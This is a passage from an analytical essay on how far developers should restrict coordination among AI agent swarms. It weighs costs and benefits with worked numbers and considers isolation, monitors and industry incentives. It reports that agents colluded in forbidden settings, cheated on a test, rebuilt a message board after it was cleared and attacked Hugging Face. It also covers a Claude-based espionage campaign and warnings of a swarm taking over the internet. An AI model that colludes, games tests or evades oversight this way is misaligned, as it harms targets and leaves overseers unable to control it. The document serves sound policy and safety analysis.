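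Developers would also have to train AIs to cooperate in general but not when examining one another. This may be difficult, because OpenAI's agents seem to have carried a habit of collaboration from permitted settings into forbidden ones. The argument is a good reason to let AI systems settle disputes under supervision, but a weak reason to tolerate secret deals, because people could not tell in advance whether a deal was a truce or a conspiracy against them.

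### Whether catastrophic stakes settle the matter

People who fear a catastrophe may think all of these comparisons leave out the most important risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could seize control of computers across the internet in as little as six months, as Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'*. If that is possible, some delay to research may seem trivial compared with the benefit of making it less likely.

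The arithmetic appears to support this. Raise H in the invented example from 1,000 to 1,000,000 and leave B at 4. If the harm per incident stays the same, the measure pays for itself as soon as it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than

B/H = 4 / 1,000,000,

or four in a million.

Anderson also gives reasons to expect H to grow. He suggests that agents with ambitious goals get stuck more often and need more resources, so they are more likely to recruit others. Swarms would then tend to form around ambitious goals. He concedes that the Hugging Face attack is mixed evidence, because the agents looked for help when stuck but stayed focused on passing a test.

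However, H′ grows with H. The table uses the earlier values of 1% and 0.4% for the chance of harmful coordination and shows how much a restriction saves before subtracting its cost.

| Harm done by the coordination that remains | Saved if H = 1,000 | Saved if H = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The same as before | 6 | 6,000 |
| Twice as much | 2 | 2,000 |
| Three times as much | −2 | −2,000 |

The restriction divides the chance of harmful coordination by 2.5, so it increases expected harm if hidden coordination is more than 2.5 times as harmful as open coordination. This happens in the last row, and higher stakes make the increase a thousand times larger.

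Anderson adds to this worry by arguing that anything that destroys only some swarms leaves the more persistent and better hidden ones. OpenAI once unknowingly cleared the agents' original message board, and the agents eventually set it up again. But a restriction that made harmful coordination a hundred times less likely would still lower the risk even if the remaining cases were fifty times as harmful. Catastrophic stakes therefore favour strict isolation over partial restrictions, provided the isolation works.

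High stakes also affect B, because conflict between agents might be catastrophic too. Suppose a conflict would also do harm worth 1,000,000, and isolating the agents raises its chance from 0.1% to 0.5%. That adds 4,000 to B, more than the 2,000 that the restriction saves when hidden coordination is twice as harmful. Nobody knows the real probabilities. The evidence for harmful coordination is currently stronger, because it includes an attack on a real company, while most fights between agents took place in experiments.

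Isolation could also make some conflicts less likely. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, warns that letting agents interact gives attackers more to exploit and makes it harder to predict how a cyber-incident might escalate. Isolation's effect on conflict probably depends on who controls the agents. A company can switch off two of its own agents if they conflict, so it has little need for them to negotiate, but no one can switch off both agents when they belong to hostile states.

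In military use, too little restriction and too much are both serious dangers. War on the Rocks' *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI* urges defence establishments to act before swarms enter chains of command, because swarms can outpace existing oversight. Limiting contact among one side's agents might keep them from escalating together, but cutting contact between opposing sides' agents could remove the quickest way to explain an accident. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their governments in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, partly so that they could explain accidents quickly.

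Another objection is that restrictions could slow safety research, which also uses teams of agents. If such research could lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, it would be worth 1,000 at these stakes, and a restriction that halved its progress would lose 500 of that. This loss is much more than 4, though still less than the 2,000 that the restriction saves. In practice it could be smaller, because teams like Anthropic's are small and share their results in a forum that an operator can read. The objection is a good reason to exempt such teams from the strictest measures, but it doesn't justify private channels or very large groups.

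### Restricting alone

A developer that restricts its own agents may lose business to one that doesn't. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, compare this to a hundred fishing boats whose captains hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the other ten return with all the fish. Next time, fewer captains may be willing to turn back. Well-behaved agents could lose out in the same way to agents that ignore the rules.

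Suppose that five developers each do a fifth of the world's agent work, and that the risk is proportional to the amount of unrestricted work. If all five apply a measure, they prevent harm worth 6 and lose cooperation worth 4. If only one applies it, that developer prevents harm worth 1.2 and loses cooperation worth 0.8, so the world is still better off.

The developer itself is worse off, because even if the five developers would bear all the harm equally, it gets back only a fifth of the 1.2, or 0.24, and gives up the whole 0.8. If all five restrict, each gains 1.2 and gives up 0.8. The developers themselves therefore face a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each prefers universal restriction to none but does better by leaving the restricting to others.

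The objection explains why developers may not restrict their agents voluntarily, but it doesn't show that a developer who does restrict them harms the public. Restricting them could harm the public if customers left for less careful rivals and the careful developer lost its influence over how the technology develops. Franzen reports that in September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to taking the first step of a three-part plan to slow AI development, without waiting for other companies. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, told Axios that there is no way out of the trap without rules "enforced uniformly and fairly".

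Even if the same rules applied to every developer, some people would still want their agents to do harm. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used Claude to divide an espionage campaign into innocent-looking tasks and hand them to other copies of Claude. The group had no interest in restricting its own agents, so only the model's developer or the targets' defences could have stopped the campaign.

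### A test, a research swarm and a market

How much to restrict agents also depends on where they work. Reid and colleagues distinguish settings where one organisation governs all the agents, settings where several organisations accept shared rules, and open environments where nobody is in charge. An organisation's own controls cover the whole system in the first setting, but only part of it in the other two.

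A single developer has a strong case for isolation when testing agents that should work alone. Cooperation would spoil the results, so B is close to zero. In the example with hidden coordination, isolation saved only 2, but even that is worth having when almost no benefit is lost.

Secure test environments may not be enough, though. Cotra calls relying only on them a "losing battle", because agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months. She wants developers to find ways to make models less inclined to cheat on tests. Krueger compares the Hugging Face incident to taking the handcuffs off a group of prisoners, since OpenAI had removed some of its usual safeguards for the test. According to Anderson, OpenAI had intentionally turned off its monitoring systems during those evaluations. A developer may need to remove a model's refusals to measure what it can do, but removing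 them is a reason to leave the monitoring on.

An internal research swarm is a harder case because sharing results is useful. The company controls every agent, so it can provide a common forum, prohibit private channels and read the records. Anderson recommends that the monitor always be a different model from the agents it watches, preferably from a different family, so it is less likely to fail in the same way as they do.

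The possible harm is also larger, since agents that help build new models may have access to a company's most sensitive systems. The company can reduce H directly. Reid and colleagues recommend limiting the tools available to the agents collectively and capping their numbers, computing resources and total spending. Researchers' agents could then discuss their results freely without being able to copy a model's weights or change the software that monitors the agents. They would lose little useful cooperation, and a conspiracy among them could do less damage.

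When several firms trade on one platform, the platform can require them to test their agents together, report incidents and accept monitoring of the whole market. It can also place strict limits on rival sellers' pricing agents, because B is small for those agents, and looser limits on agents that share a delivery network or a computing service.

Even basic rules are hard to enforce on the open internet. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and could find only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents. If those were all the principals, each had almost 90 agents on average. A cap on group size would do little there, because one person's agents could appear to belong to many unrelated people.

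A firm that sends agents into an open environment has two main options. It can give them narrow tasks, such as answering standard questions or extracting data from forms, so that other agents gain little by recruiting them. Or it can deploy more flexible agents and have them deal mainly with agents that follow the same voluntary standards for identity and reputation. Reid and colleagues consider the systems behind those standards largely immature, so narrow tasks are the safer choice for now, although they sacrifice much of what makes an agent useful. Some firms may face this choice without realising it, because a customer-service system designed for people becomes part of an open environment as soon as customers send their own agents to use it.
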